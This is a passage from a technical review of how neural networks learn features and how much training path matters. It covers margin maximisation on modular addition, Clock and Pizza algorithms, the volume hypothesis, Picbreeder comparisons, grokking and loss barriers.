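In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. Each neuron adds (u(a) + v(b))² w(c) to the score of answer c. The margin is the smallest gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score over all p² input pairs (a, b).

Larger weights would increase the margin of any correct network, so the theorem compares networks with the same *L_{2,3} norm*. To compute this norm, one takes the length of each neuron's full list of weights, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root. Morwani and colleagues proved that with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network of maximum margin has two properties:

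- Each neuron uses a single frequency, which is the same in u, v and w. The phases of u and v (the positions of their peaks) add up to the phase of w.
- Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The proof first averages the gap over all pairs and all wrong answers. A neuron's contribution to this average is a sum with one term per frequency. When the phases are aligned, each term is the product of the sizes of that frequency's waves in u, v and w. The norm limits the sum of the squared sizes, and for a given sum the product is largest when the three sizes are equal. If x_j is their common size at frequency j, the best neuron is the one that maximises

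Σ_j x_j³, subject to Σ_j x_j² = 1.

A neuron with all its squared size in one frequency scores 1. With an even split over two frequencies, each x_j is about 0.71, and the two cubes add up to about 0.71. An even split over all 35 frequencies of p = 71 scores only 0.17. Even a 90/10 split of the squared size between two frequencies scores 0.89, so any mixing lowers the average margin.

This preference depends on the exponent. If the cubes were squares, the quantity to maximise would equal the quantity held fixed, so every mixture would score 1 and nothing would push a neuron towards a single frequency. The cube arises because a squaring neuron multiplies its two incoming waves and the outgoing weights supply a third factor. In a linear network, each neuron supplies only one incoming and one outgoing factor, which gives squares. This matches the earlier finding that the hidden layer of a linear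 network can rotate freely.

The second property has a different cause. In a maximum-margin network, the right answer outscores every wrong answer by the same amount, for every pair of inputs. That pattern of scores contains all the frequencies, and each neuron contributes only one, so the network needs neurons at every frequency.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers, using neurons that raise their input to the power k. The cubes become (k + 1)th powers, so the preference for a single frequency is stronger. For four numbers, an even split over two frequencies gives about 0.35, compared with 0.71 for two numbers.

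### Why the choice of norm matters

The L_{2,3} norm makes the proof tractable because it doesn't change when one neuron is replaced by two that each produce half its output. The same replacement would raise the sum of squared weights, which ordinary weight decay penalises, by 26 per cent. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, object that the L_{2,3} penalty is non-standard and leaves the dynamics of standard training unexplained.

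The theorem also describes a global optimum. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier result that the best solutions under an explicit penalty approach the maximum margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. The general theorem for gradient descent on homogeneous networks concerns the Euclidean norm of the weights and guarantees only a KKT point, which may not be a global optimum. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether training reaches the solution that Morwani and colleagues describe.

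### How close trained networks come

Morwani and colleagues trained 500 squaring neurons on addition modulo 71, using full-batch gradient descent for 40,000 steps and an L_{2,3} penalty of strength 0.0001. Because the gradients shrink as the fit improves, they doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2. The margin approached the theoretical maximum.

The share of the squared size of a neuron's incoming weights that belongs to its strongest frequency measures how clean the neuron is. In the network with squaring neurons and the unusual penalty, this share was almost exactly 1 for every neuron. In a network with ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the shares clustered around 0.9. Both networks spread their neurons almost evenly over the frequencies. The ReLU network lies outside the theorem, so a strong preference for one frequency does not require squaring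 neurons or the unusual penalty. It does not require random batches either.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern for sums of four numbers modulo 47. Their network had 2,944 neurons and trained on half of the roughly 4.9 million possible inputs.

A network can also solve the task without single-frequency neurons. Morwani and colleagues describe one that works as a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair (a, b) and weights spread evenly over all frequencies. For p = 71 and the same L_{2,3} norm, this design's margin is at most about a sixth of the maximum. But it needs 10,082 neurons, and their experiment used only 500, so the experiment does not test whether training would avoid a lookup table in a network wide enough to hold one.

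### How frequencies compete inside a neuron

He et al. studied how a neuron arrives at a single frequency. They trained 512 ReLU neurons on all pairs modulo 23 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights came to follow one cosine wave almost perfectly, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Within each frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, which lets the errors of individual neurons cancel.

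At the start, every neuron contains all 11 frequencies in random proportions. He and colleagues proved that the frequencies within a neuron compete when the neurons are squaring neurons with small starting weights. The winner has a large initial size and a small *phase misalignment*, meaning that its incoming and outgoing phases are already close to the required relation. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine the winner.

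Small initial differences can decide which frequency a neuron settles on. If the phases are already aligned and the three waves of each frequency have equal size x, the frequency contributes x³. Adding a layer to the earlier example with two interchangeable inputs produced the same cubic form, and a starting lead of 20 per cent then gave one input almost all of the output. Before that, when the form was quadratic, the ratio between the two inputs stayed fixed.

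The same exponent therefore makes single-frequency neurons optimal and moves training towards them. If the encoding favours no frequency, unlike the encoding in the earlier example from Alternating Gradient Flows, the exponent also makes the frequency each neuron settles on highly path-dependent.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that in a generalised version of modular addition, each neuron again keeps one frequency, and each frequency appears in nearly the same number of neurons.

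Training does not always leave each neuron with one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) showed that a neuron trained alone on the task may stop responding altogether, or stay active and memorise a single entry of the addition table. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found that some neurons in narrow networks carry a weaker second frequency, and that such neurons become less common as the layers get wider.

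### Which frequencies survive

Networks with a single hidden layer and one-hot inputs (all zeros except for a single 1) use all the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with more hidden layers, or with a trainable *embedding* (a learned list of numbers for each input), use only a handful, and they say they don't know why. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, cannot explain this alone, because Morwani and colleagues trained ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay and those networks still used every frequency.

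A few frequencies are enough for the right answer to score clearly higher than the others. McCracken and colleagues proved a bound for networks whose score is a sum of cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. According to their formula, four frequencies are enough at a modulus of 59 to give a margin above 0.4 with probability at least one half. At a modulus of 590, six are enough for a margin above 0.6. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so many different sets of frequencies are adequate.

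*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines which frequencies a network keeps. The networks learned addition modulo 59, with an embedding of 128 numbers per input and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each frequency corresponds to a circle in the embedding, with the 59 inputs arranged around it in a particular order. Random starting weights contain a weak version of all 29 circles, and typically three to five survive training.

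The main predictor of whether a circle survived was its *initial signal*, which is its squared size in the starting embedding. Ding and colleagues took 10 random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the train-test split. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and the fraction of runs in which it survived was 0.85. A stronger initial signal made survival more likely, but the embedding alone did not determine which frequencies survived.

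They also changed the signal directly. A frequency survived in nearly every run when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely survived when they made it much weaker. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation. In another test, they gave two frequencies a strong signal and almost removed the others. The stronger of the two always survived, but one of the nearly removed frequencies sometimes recovered and survived instead of the other strong one.

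How fast a circle grows at the start matters too. A linear classifier that used both the signal and its early rate of change separated surviving from dying frequencies with 83.8 per cent accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that all of them die would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time, so the classifier's accuracy is impressive only if Ding and colleagues tested it on roughly equal numbers of surviving and dying frequencies.

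The frequencies also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, it could no longer do the task. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. When the starting embedding contained only the two frequencies that were strongest at the end of an earlier run, the network learned to solve the task with those two, but when it contained two random frequencies, the network ended up with at least three circles.

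More frequencies survived training when the embeddings were larger, and fewer survived when weight decay was stronger. Without weight decay, all of them survived, but the network failed to generalise to unseen pairs.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks with the same frequencies may still combine them differently. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer places each number on a circle and adds the angles of a and b, as you would add hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the *Clock* algorithm and report a second method, the *Pizza* algorithm.

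The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs (1, 3) and (0, 4) both add up to 4, and their midpoints both lie in the direction of 2 o'clock. The direction of the midpoint therefore determines the sum. But the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. The pairs (5, 11) and (0, 6) have different sums, but both midpoints lie at the centre and have no direction, so they can't be used to distinguish the two sums.

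This difference appears in the scores. With ω = 2πk/p, the two algorithms give answer c the scores

Clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm less confident when the two numbers being added are nearly opposite each other on the circle. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one frequency's circle are usually not opposite on another's.

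Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one standard and one with constant attention. They measured how much the correct answer's logit depended on the distance a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. The standard transformer scored 0.85, which fits the Clock algorithm, and the constant-attention model scored 0.17, which fits the Pizza algorithm. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

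A plausible reason is that the Clock algorithm must multiply its inputs, which attention makes easy, whereas the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can compute. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to the settings or starting weights can change which algorithm a network learns, and that some networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. However, their main comparison changes the architecture, so it is better evidence of the effect of attention than of how much networks trained from different seeds differ.

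### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the two algorithms are versions of a single one. They trained fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers, including the two kinds of transformer that Zhong and colleagues had compared. In every network's first layer, nearly every neuron responded to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency. Once they relabelled the numbers in the order they appear on the circle for each neuron's frequency, neurons from the different architectures looked alike.

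On their account, such a neuron is active when the answer is in a group of neighbouring numbers on its circle. They call this group an *approximate coset*. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so groups from several frequencies may have only one number in common. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. McCracken and colleagues therefore call the algorithm the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

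To test this, they replaced the neurons' activity with fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent across many settings. In the deeper layers of transformers, simple waves in a and b were not enough, so they had to add waves in a + b.

The two accounts are compatible because they describe networks at different levels. The abstract algorithm specifies that neurons use a few frequencies and pick out overlapping groups of answers, but not how the network computes them. Clock and Pizza networks both fit this description but differ measurably in which pairs are difficult for them. For understanding what a single neuron represents, this difference matters less than the accounts' agreement that each first-layer neuron has one frequency.

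### What chance decides and what symmetry provides

In a wide network with one hidden layer, the implicit bias of training leads each neuron to a single frequency and determines how its phases relate. The starting weights determine which frequency each neuron gets. In networks that keep only a few frequencies, the starting weights also strongly influence which frequencies survive, while the architecture and weight decay affect how many do. Two runs can therefore differ in nearly every neuron even though each neuron has a single frequency, so path-dependence alone does not make neurons polysemantic.

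A neuron is "clean" here if it has one frequency. Such a neuron responds to about half of all the numbers, so it would look thoroughly mixed if each number counted as a feature. A neuron that memorises one entry of the addition table has a simple meaning in terms of numbers but mixes all the frequencies.

Margin maximisation can also favour mixing. Morwani and colleagues analysed *sparse parity*, in which each input is 1 or −1 and the answer is the product of k of the inputs. In a maximum-margin network whose neurons raise their weighted sum of inputs to the power k, every neuron that responds at all gives equal-sized weights to the k relevant inputs and zero weight to the others. A neuron's contribution is proportional to the product of its weights on the relevant inputs, so it is zero if any of those weights is zero. If each input counts as a feature, each of these neurons mixes k features.

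Modular addition avoids this because of its symmetry. Adding the same number to a and to the answer leaves the addition table unchanged. The average margin therefore splits into a separate term for each frequency, and a neuron gains no extra margin by combining two of them. Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for some other *groups*, which are sets of operations, such as the reorderings of a list, that combine according to fixed rules. Each group's building blocks take the place of frequencies. For groups in general, each neuron in a maximum-margin network still uses one building block, but some building blocks may go unused.

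Natural text and images have no known symmetry that separates their features this way. Some features are much more common than others, and many occur together, so combining two of them in one neuron might increase the margin. The theorem also assumes that the network classifies every possible input correctly and has at least eight neurons per frequency. A language model cannot predict every continuation, and it probably has more features than neurons.

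## Experiments that replace SGD or change the route

The margin theorems and solved models show how gradient training can favour some networks over others, but not how much of the outcome is due to gradient training, because the architecture also makes some functions easier to express than others. Researchers have tried to separate these influences by using other methods, such as random guessing or evolution, to find weights that fit the same data, then comparing the resulting networks with SGD-trained ones.

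### What random weights compute

Random weights produce some functions more often than others. Take a single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w1, w2 and b are random numbers between −1 and 1, the neuron outputs 0 on all four possible inputs with probability 13/48, or about 27 per cent. It computes AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, with probability 1/48, or about 2 per cent.

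Suppose the training data are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all with the target 0. Only "always 0" and AND fit these examples. Drawing random weights until they fit gives "always 0" in 13 cases out of 14. This procedure is therefore strongly biased towards 0 on the remaining input, (1, 1), although it uses no optimiser. The bias helps if the true answer for that input is 0 but hurts otherwise.

The *volume hypothesis* extends the same reasoning to large networks. Under this hypothesis, the weights that fit the training data and generalise well take up far more of weight space than those that fit it and generalise badly. SGD would then generalise well mainly because most of the solutions that fit the data do, and its own implicit bias would be secondary.

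### How often SGD finds each function

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez et al., 2018) compared SGD with random sampling on small Boolean functions, and two variants of SGD found each function about as often as random sampling did. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez et al., 2020) made the same comparison for standard networks and datasets.

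Mingard and colleagues' main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. They trained it a million times on 10,000 images, each time from a different random start, and stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded the labels each trained network gave to the same 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of labels, and they treated each set as a different function.

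Guessing weights that fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so they estimated the result of random sampling by drawing a million samples from a *Gaussian process*. This statistical model gives the predictions of an infinitely wide network with random weights, given that the network fits the training data.

The two methods agreed closely. The 913 functions that both found made up 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random samples. The frequencies of the most common functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten between the two methods, whereas an average function has a probability of about 10^−30. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and several variants of SGD, including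 Adam. They concluded that most of the bias is already present before training.

The agreement is strong evidence about behaviour, but the 913 matching functions are not independent confirmations. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of 100 error rates, one per image. If SGD and random sampling misclassify the same difficult images, they will agree on all the functions that combine those mistakes.

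The agreement also depends on the data. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the training labels, the average error was 13.4 per cent for the trained networks and 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3 per cent of the random samples, but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs. They attribute this to a weaker bias towards simple functions in networks that fit noisy labels. The details of the optimiser then affect the result more.

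### Guess-and-check training

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, sampled real networks instead of using a Gaussian process. Their *guess-and-check* procedure draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. With few training examples, this and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

They also confirmed that networks can fit the training data and still fail on test points. In a toy problem with 11 training points, they used SGD to find such networks by changing the loss to reward mistakes on five test points. Ordinary SGD did not end up at these solutions. This is compatible with the volume hypothesis, but also with an implicit bias that steers SGD away from them.

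The number of guesses required limits the method. Randomly labelling n examples in two classes gets every label right with probability 1/2^n, which *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) uses as its baseline. For 32 examples, this is about one in 4.3 billion. Networks can beat the baseline when the task suits them, but the method is not feasible for large datasets or many classes.

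Peleg and Hein found that guess-and-check generalised worse than SGD in experiments with at most 32 training examples. They attributed the earlier result of Chiang and colleagues to the choice of initialisation and loss normalisation.

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues accepted the earlier result but disputed its explanation. They reproduced the result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture they had designed to have no preference for simple functions. They concluded that guess-and-check works because of how the architecture turns weights into functions, and that "loss landscapes" is a misleading name for this.

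### The effect of more data and wider layers

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the conflicting results came from different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets. Yang and colleagues had used larger ones and a simulation method from physics. In many of their models, the typical network with low training loss generalised about as well as an SGD-trained one, or better.

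To cover the range in between, Pakman and colleagues trained on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing in ten classes. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. A random walk changed a few weights at a time and became less likely to return to any combination of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. The corrections needed to even out the visits show how many networks have each combination. From these counts, they found the most common test accuracy among networks with a perfect training score and compared it with the test accuracy that gradient training reached.

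Across three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew. Similarly, Mingard and colleagues found that their two sets of probabilities agreed more closely with 20,000 training images than with 1,000. If this pattern holds, the case for the volume hypothesis is weakest on the small training sets where guess-and-check is practical. But 600 images is still a small training set, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

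*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation (the model from the section on theorems), guess-and-check generalises worse as the layers get wider and better as the network gets deeper. It also proves that gradient descent generalises better than guess-and-check in the wide case, so at least there, the optimiser contributes to generalisation beyond the effect of volume alone.

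Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for random sampling. They considered a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all those that fit n training examples to a given precision. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can also express the true function, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most about

wdWD/n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. For example, if W = 100, D = 10, w = 5 and d = 2, the numerator is 10,000. The large network has 90,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, so the bound is much better than one would expect from its size.

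The proof relies on the many ways to embed a small network in a large one. Each embedding must tolerate small changes to its weights, because a single exact setting has no volume. A function that a small network can express therefore takes up a large volume in the large network's weight space.

The bound still gets worse with width, and it does not show that random sampling matches SGD. Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt a small fraction ε of the labels. In a suitable limit, the bound is then proportional to Wε, again ignoring logarithms. With 100 neurons per layer and 1 per cent of the labels corrupted, Wε is about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

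### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal neurons

These experiments compare predictions, which can agree even when the hidden neurons differ. In the comparison by Mingard and colleagues, the Gaussian process has no individual hidden neurons, so its agreement with SGD can't show that SGD and random sampling produce the same features.

The earlier network with two hidden neurons can classify the training examples (2, 1) and (−2, 1) correctly with different features. If the neurons' weights point in random directions, guess-and-check accepts every network in which each example activates at least one neuron, since all of these networks classify both examples correctly. About 48 per cent of the accepted networks have a separate neuron for each example, and in the other 52 per cent at least one neuron responds to both.

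Mingard and colleagues counted accepted networks by their predicted labels, and Pakman and colleagues counted them by accuracy, so their results don't show whether SGD produces more monosemantic neurons than random sampling does. Researchers could extend random sampling to features by counting accepted networks by what their neurons respond to. The optimiser could affect neurons much more than accuracy, just as the learning rate in the decoder networks affected neurons far more than it affected the loss.

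### Training without batch noise

A less drastic experiment keeps gradient descent but computes every step from the full dataset. Geiping and colleagues did this in 2022. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, full-batch gradient descent with explicit regularisation performed comparably to SGD, so batch noise is not necessary for good generalisation. But the explicit regularisation may replace a bias that the noise would have supplied, so the result does not show that the network could generalise well without such a bias.

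Mingard and colleagues found that, with Adam and the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification), the average test error on handwritten digits rose from 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 images to 2.20 per cent with 128 and 2.67 per cent with 512. Raising the learning rate fourfold reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14 per cent, about the same as for batches of 128. With squared error as the loss, larger batches generalised better. The effect of small-batch noise on accuracy therefore depends on the loss, and a larger learning rate can partly replace that noise.

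These differences are small compared with the gap between a network that generalises and one that performs at chance. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared 11 gradient-based training methods and two others on a standard image classifier, and all of them generalised far better than a linear model. Mingard and colleagues therefore separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of how tuning can improve them, and they think the choice of optimiser matters mainly for the second.

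Full-batch training could still change individual neurons. Batch noise can make neurons vanish or merge, as described in the section on random batches, and a full-batch network with the same accuracy might keep those neurons. But the full-batch runs on modular addition also produced clean neurons, so clean neurons don't require noise.

### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same image

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared hidden neurons directly. Their networks take a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output its colour. Running a network on every pixel produces an image that shows the network's entire behaviour. Each hidden neuron also has an activation at every pixel, so the researchers could display each neuron as its own image, with red for low values and blue for high ones.

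The comparison began with networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents. The software then mutated and combined the networks that generated those images, changing their weights and sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors had no fixed target and could continue from images that others had published.

Kumar and colleagues selected images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rewrote each evolved network as a fully connected one that performed the same computation, with extra neurons to carry values unchanged through the layers. They then trained the same architecture from random weights to reproduce the image. They call this procedure conventional SGD, but each of its 100,000 steps used all 65,536 pixels, so batch noise can't explain the results.

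The trained networks reproduced the images almost perfectly, but their hidden neurons looked very different from those in the evolved networks. In the evolved network that drew the skull, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's hidden neurons showed irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull matched only in the output.

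The researchers also varied one weight at a time over a range of values and redrew the image. In the evolved networks, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth, make the skull wink or swing the apple's stem. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the image and broke its symmetry.

### Fractured and unified representations

Kumar and colleagues call the pattern in the trained networks a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network uses separate mechanisms for what could be one concept, and entangled because mechanisms for independent things interfere with each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network reuses one mechanism for each concept and keeps independent concepts apart.

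The function |x| illustrates fracture. One network has a hidden neuron that computes |x| and an output weight of 1. Another has two ReLU neurons, one active for positive x and one for negative x, each with an output weight of 1. Both networks output 2 at x = 2 and at x = −2. Raising the first network's output weight to 1.5 changes both values to 3. Raising one of the second network's output weights to 1.5 changes only one value to 3, so the function is no longer symmetric.

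*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this difference in causal terms, as two representations that agree on all observed outputs but can still respond differently to an intervention. This explains why ordinary tests would not reveal fracture, but it restates the hypothesis without adding new evidence for it.

Fracture can occur without polysemanticity. In the second network for |x|, the function is split between neurons, but each neuron has one clear meaning. Entanglement is closer to polysemanticity, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that polysemantic neurons are a likely consequence of fractured and entangled circuits. Their images don't test this, and a shortage of neurons could also produce polysemantic neurons.

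### What the Picbreeder comparison can support

Kumar and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the difference between the trained and evolved networks. Networks that used only ReLUs, instead of the evolved networks' mixture of waves, bell curves and other functions, had similarly disorganised neurons. To test whether a rotation of the layer was hiding a tidy representation, they redrew the trained skull network's activity along its *principal components*, the directions in which it varies most. The images became only slightly more orderly. Changing random combinations of weights instead of single ones still distorted the trained skull and left the evolved one recognisable.

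The evidence is less conclusive about the cause. Kumar and colleagues chose three images from the thousands on Picbreeder and judged their organisation mainly by eye. They illustrated both methods with weight changes that they considered representative and that showed each method at its best, and they published the complete set. The three examples are probably not exceptions, because a 2018 study by Huizinga and colleagues, which they cite, found that well-separated controls were common in Picbreeder networks. The images do not show how common such organisation would be under other search methods.

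Human choice may have favoured networks whose weights could change without ruining the image, which is the property that changing the weights measures. Picbreeder produced new images by mutating the old networks, and visitors kept the ones they liked. A network whose mutations usually ruined the image would have had few attractive descendants. Nothing comparable pushed SGD towards such weights, because its loss depended only on how closely the network's current output matched the target image.

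Picbreeder networks also started small and grew, whereas SGD trained a complete, fully connected network directly towards the target. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a skull, so later additions could build on it. Kumar and colleagues tried training the original sparse architecture from random weights, but all three runs got stuck in poor solutions. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of gradient descent from those of gradual growth, human choice and the lack of a fixed goal.

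Woolley and Stanley (2011) used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder, but replaced the human visitors' choices with a fixed goal of reproducing the finished images. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that pursuing a fixed goal matters more than the difference between evolution and SGD. But a larger network is not necessarily more fractured, and because the experiment added a fixed goal and removed human choice at the same time, it can't separate their effects.

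The training data may also matter. Each network learned a single image, so it never needed a rule that would apply to another skull. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once, but leave the experiment to future work.

They nevertheless suggest that large language models may have fractured representations. In their tests, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not have this problem. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a list but not words at given positions in a sentence.

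Such failures are weak evidence for separate internal mechanisms, because a model could have one mechanism for addition and fail to pass it the right numbers when the objects are animals. Correct answers wouldn't rule out fracture either, since the trained skull network was fractured and made no visible mistakes. Studies of internal mechanisms are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite one in which a transformer trained on the board game Othello learned many narrow rules for particular positions instead of a general rule. That study shows fracture in one model on one task, but not how common fracture is in language models.

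### Grokked and steady training

Kumar and colleagues wonder whether *grokking*, in which a network begins to generalise correctly long after it has fitted its training data, could repair a fractured representation. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that had grokked with networks that had improved steadily.

Researchers changed the route by multiplying the starting weights by a constant, keeping the data, architecture and regularisation the same. Larger starting weights led to grokking. A run counted as grokking if it took more than twice as long to reach nearly full test accuracy as to reach nearly full training accuracy.

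One task was to classify 16-by-16 grids of tiny magnets as ordered or disordered. The *energy* of a grid depends on how many neighbouring magnets point in opposite directions. In both kinds of network, the activity of every neuron in the final hidden layer rose or fell almost perfectly with the energy. The researchers had included examples that could be classified correctly only by using the energy, which made energy the natural feature to learn.

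The other task was addition modulo 113, learned by networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. To measure how concentrated each neuron was on one frequency, Manning-Coe and colleagues split its weights into waves and divided the sum of the amplitudes' fourth powers by the square of the sum of their squares. A neuron with a single frequency scores about 0.5, because its wave counts as two equal components. A neuron split evenly over two frequencies would score about 0.25. The averages were 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steady ones, so neurons in both mostly had one frequency. These averages do not show whether the two networks used the same frequencies.

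The networks differed more in how many weights they needed. The researchers removed increasing fractions of the smallest weights in each layer and calculated the average accuracy, A, over the whole range from no weights removed to all of them. They defined compressibility as 1/(1 − A). If accuracy stayed at 100 per cent until 80 per cent of the weights were gone and then fell to zero, A would be 0.8 and the compressibility would be 5.

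In modular addition, steadily trained networks became more compressible as the starting weights got smaller, but their training loss also rose. Grokked networks showed no such trend. In the most extreme case, removing 95 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy by only 5 per cent. Manning-Coe and colleagues describe this as 25 times the compressibility of the original model and five times the best they got with grokking.

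The 25-fold figure is not a clean comparison of the two routes, because the extreme case also used ten times as much weight decay as the main experiments. The frequency score in that case fell by almost a factor of ten, which indicates that the single-frequency representation was breaking down. The finding of similar features therefore does not apply to the networks that produced the 25-fold figure.

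The compressible regime also disappeared when the researchers raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and it never appeared in the magnet task. Steady training can therefore produce more compressible networks than grokking, but it does not do so in general, and the results do not support the idea that a long delay leads to a more compressible network.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why the features were similar. They tracked a network's final linear layer separately from the earlier layers, in modular addition and two other tasks known for grokking. The earlier layers' representation of the data improved gradually, well before test accuracy rose, but the final layer overfit the training examples, which hid the improvement. In such cases, grokked and steady networks may develop their features in much the same way, even though their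 accuracy curves differ greatly.

The same method cast doubt on a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits. The unusual setup made the representation deteriorate early in training, and this deterioration produced the apparent delay in generalization. However, Chou and colleagues measured how well a whole layer separates the classes, which can improve without any single neuron becoming cleaner.

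## Repeated training runs: how far weights and behaviour diverge

The most direct way to measure path-dependence is to train the same network several times and compare the results. But a comparison may support only some of the claims that path-dependence combines. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* lists them separately. In a highly path-dependent training process:

- runs that differ only in their seeds end up with different behaviour or internal workings;
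- small changes to the setup, such as those between two laboratories using broadly the same method, also change the outcome;
- the outcomes fall into a few distinct clusters, and a run that has entered one stays there;
- circuits (parts of the network that do a particular job) survive to the end if they form early;
- the half-trained network predicts the properties of the final one;
- early interventions, such as a few special training examples, have lasting effects.

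Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that these properties occur together but had no proof. Experiments on image classifiers and small language models now provide evidence on most of the properties.

### Loss barriers

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function, so the distance between their weights is a poor measure of how far the runs diverged. Researchers often measure the *loss barrier* instead. They move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and record how far the loss rises above its level at the two ends. If the barrier is about zero, the networks are *linearly mode connected*.

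In the model whose output is ab and whose target is 1, the solutions (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss. The straight line between them crosses a barrier: at its midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the output is about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.16. The curve ab = 1, however, connects them at zero loss. Large image classifiers trained from different starting weights are usually connected by low-loss curved paths too. A barrier on the straight line therefore shows that two networks are in different linearly connected regions, but not that high loss separates them along every path.

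Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to test when the randomness of SGD stops affecting where a run ends. They trained an image classifier for a number of steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and random image alterations. They called the network stable if error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between the finished copies' weights.

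When Frankle and colleagues made the copies at the start of training, only a small network for handwritten digits was stable. For the larger networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. But these networks became stable early in training. ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier, did so after 3 per cent of its training on CIFAR-10, and the larger ResNet-50 after 20 per cent of its training on ImageNet. Copies made later have less training left in which to diverge, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length run after each copy and got the same results.

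### How small a difference separates two runs

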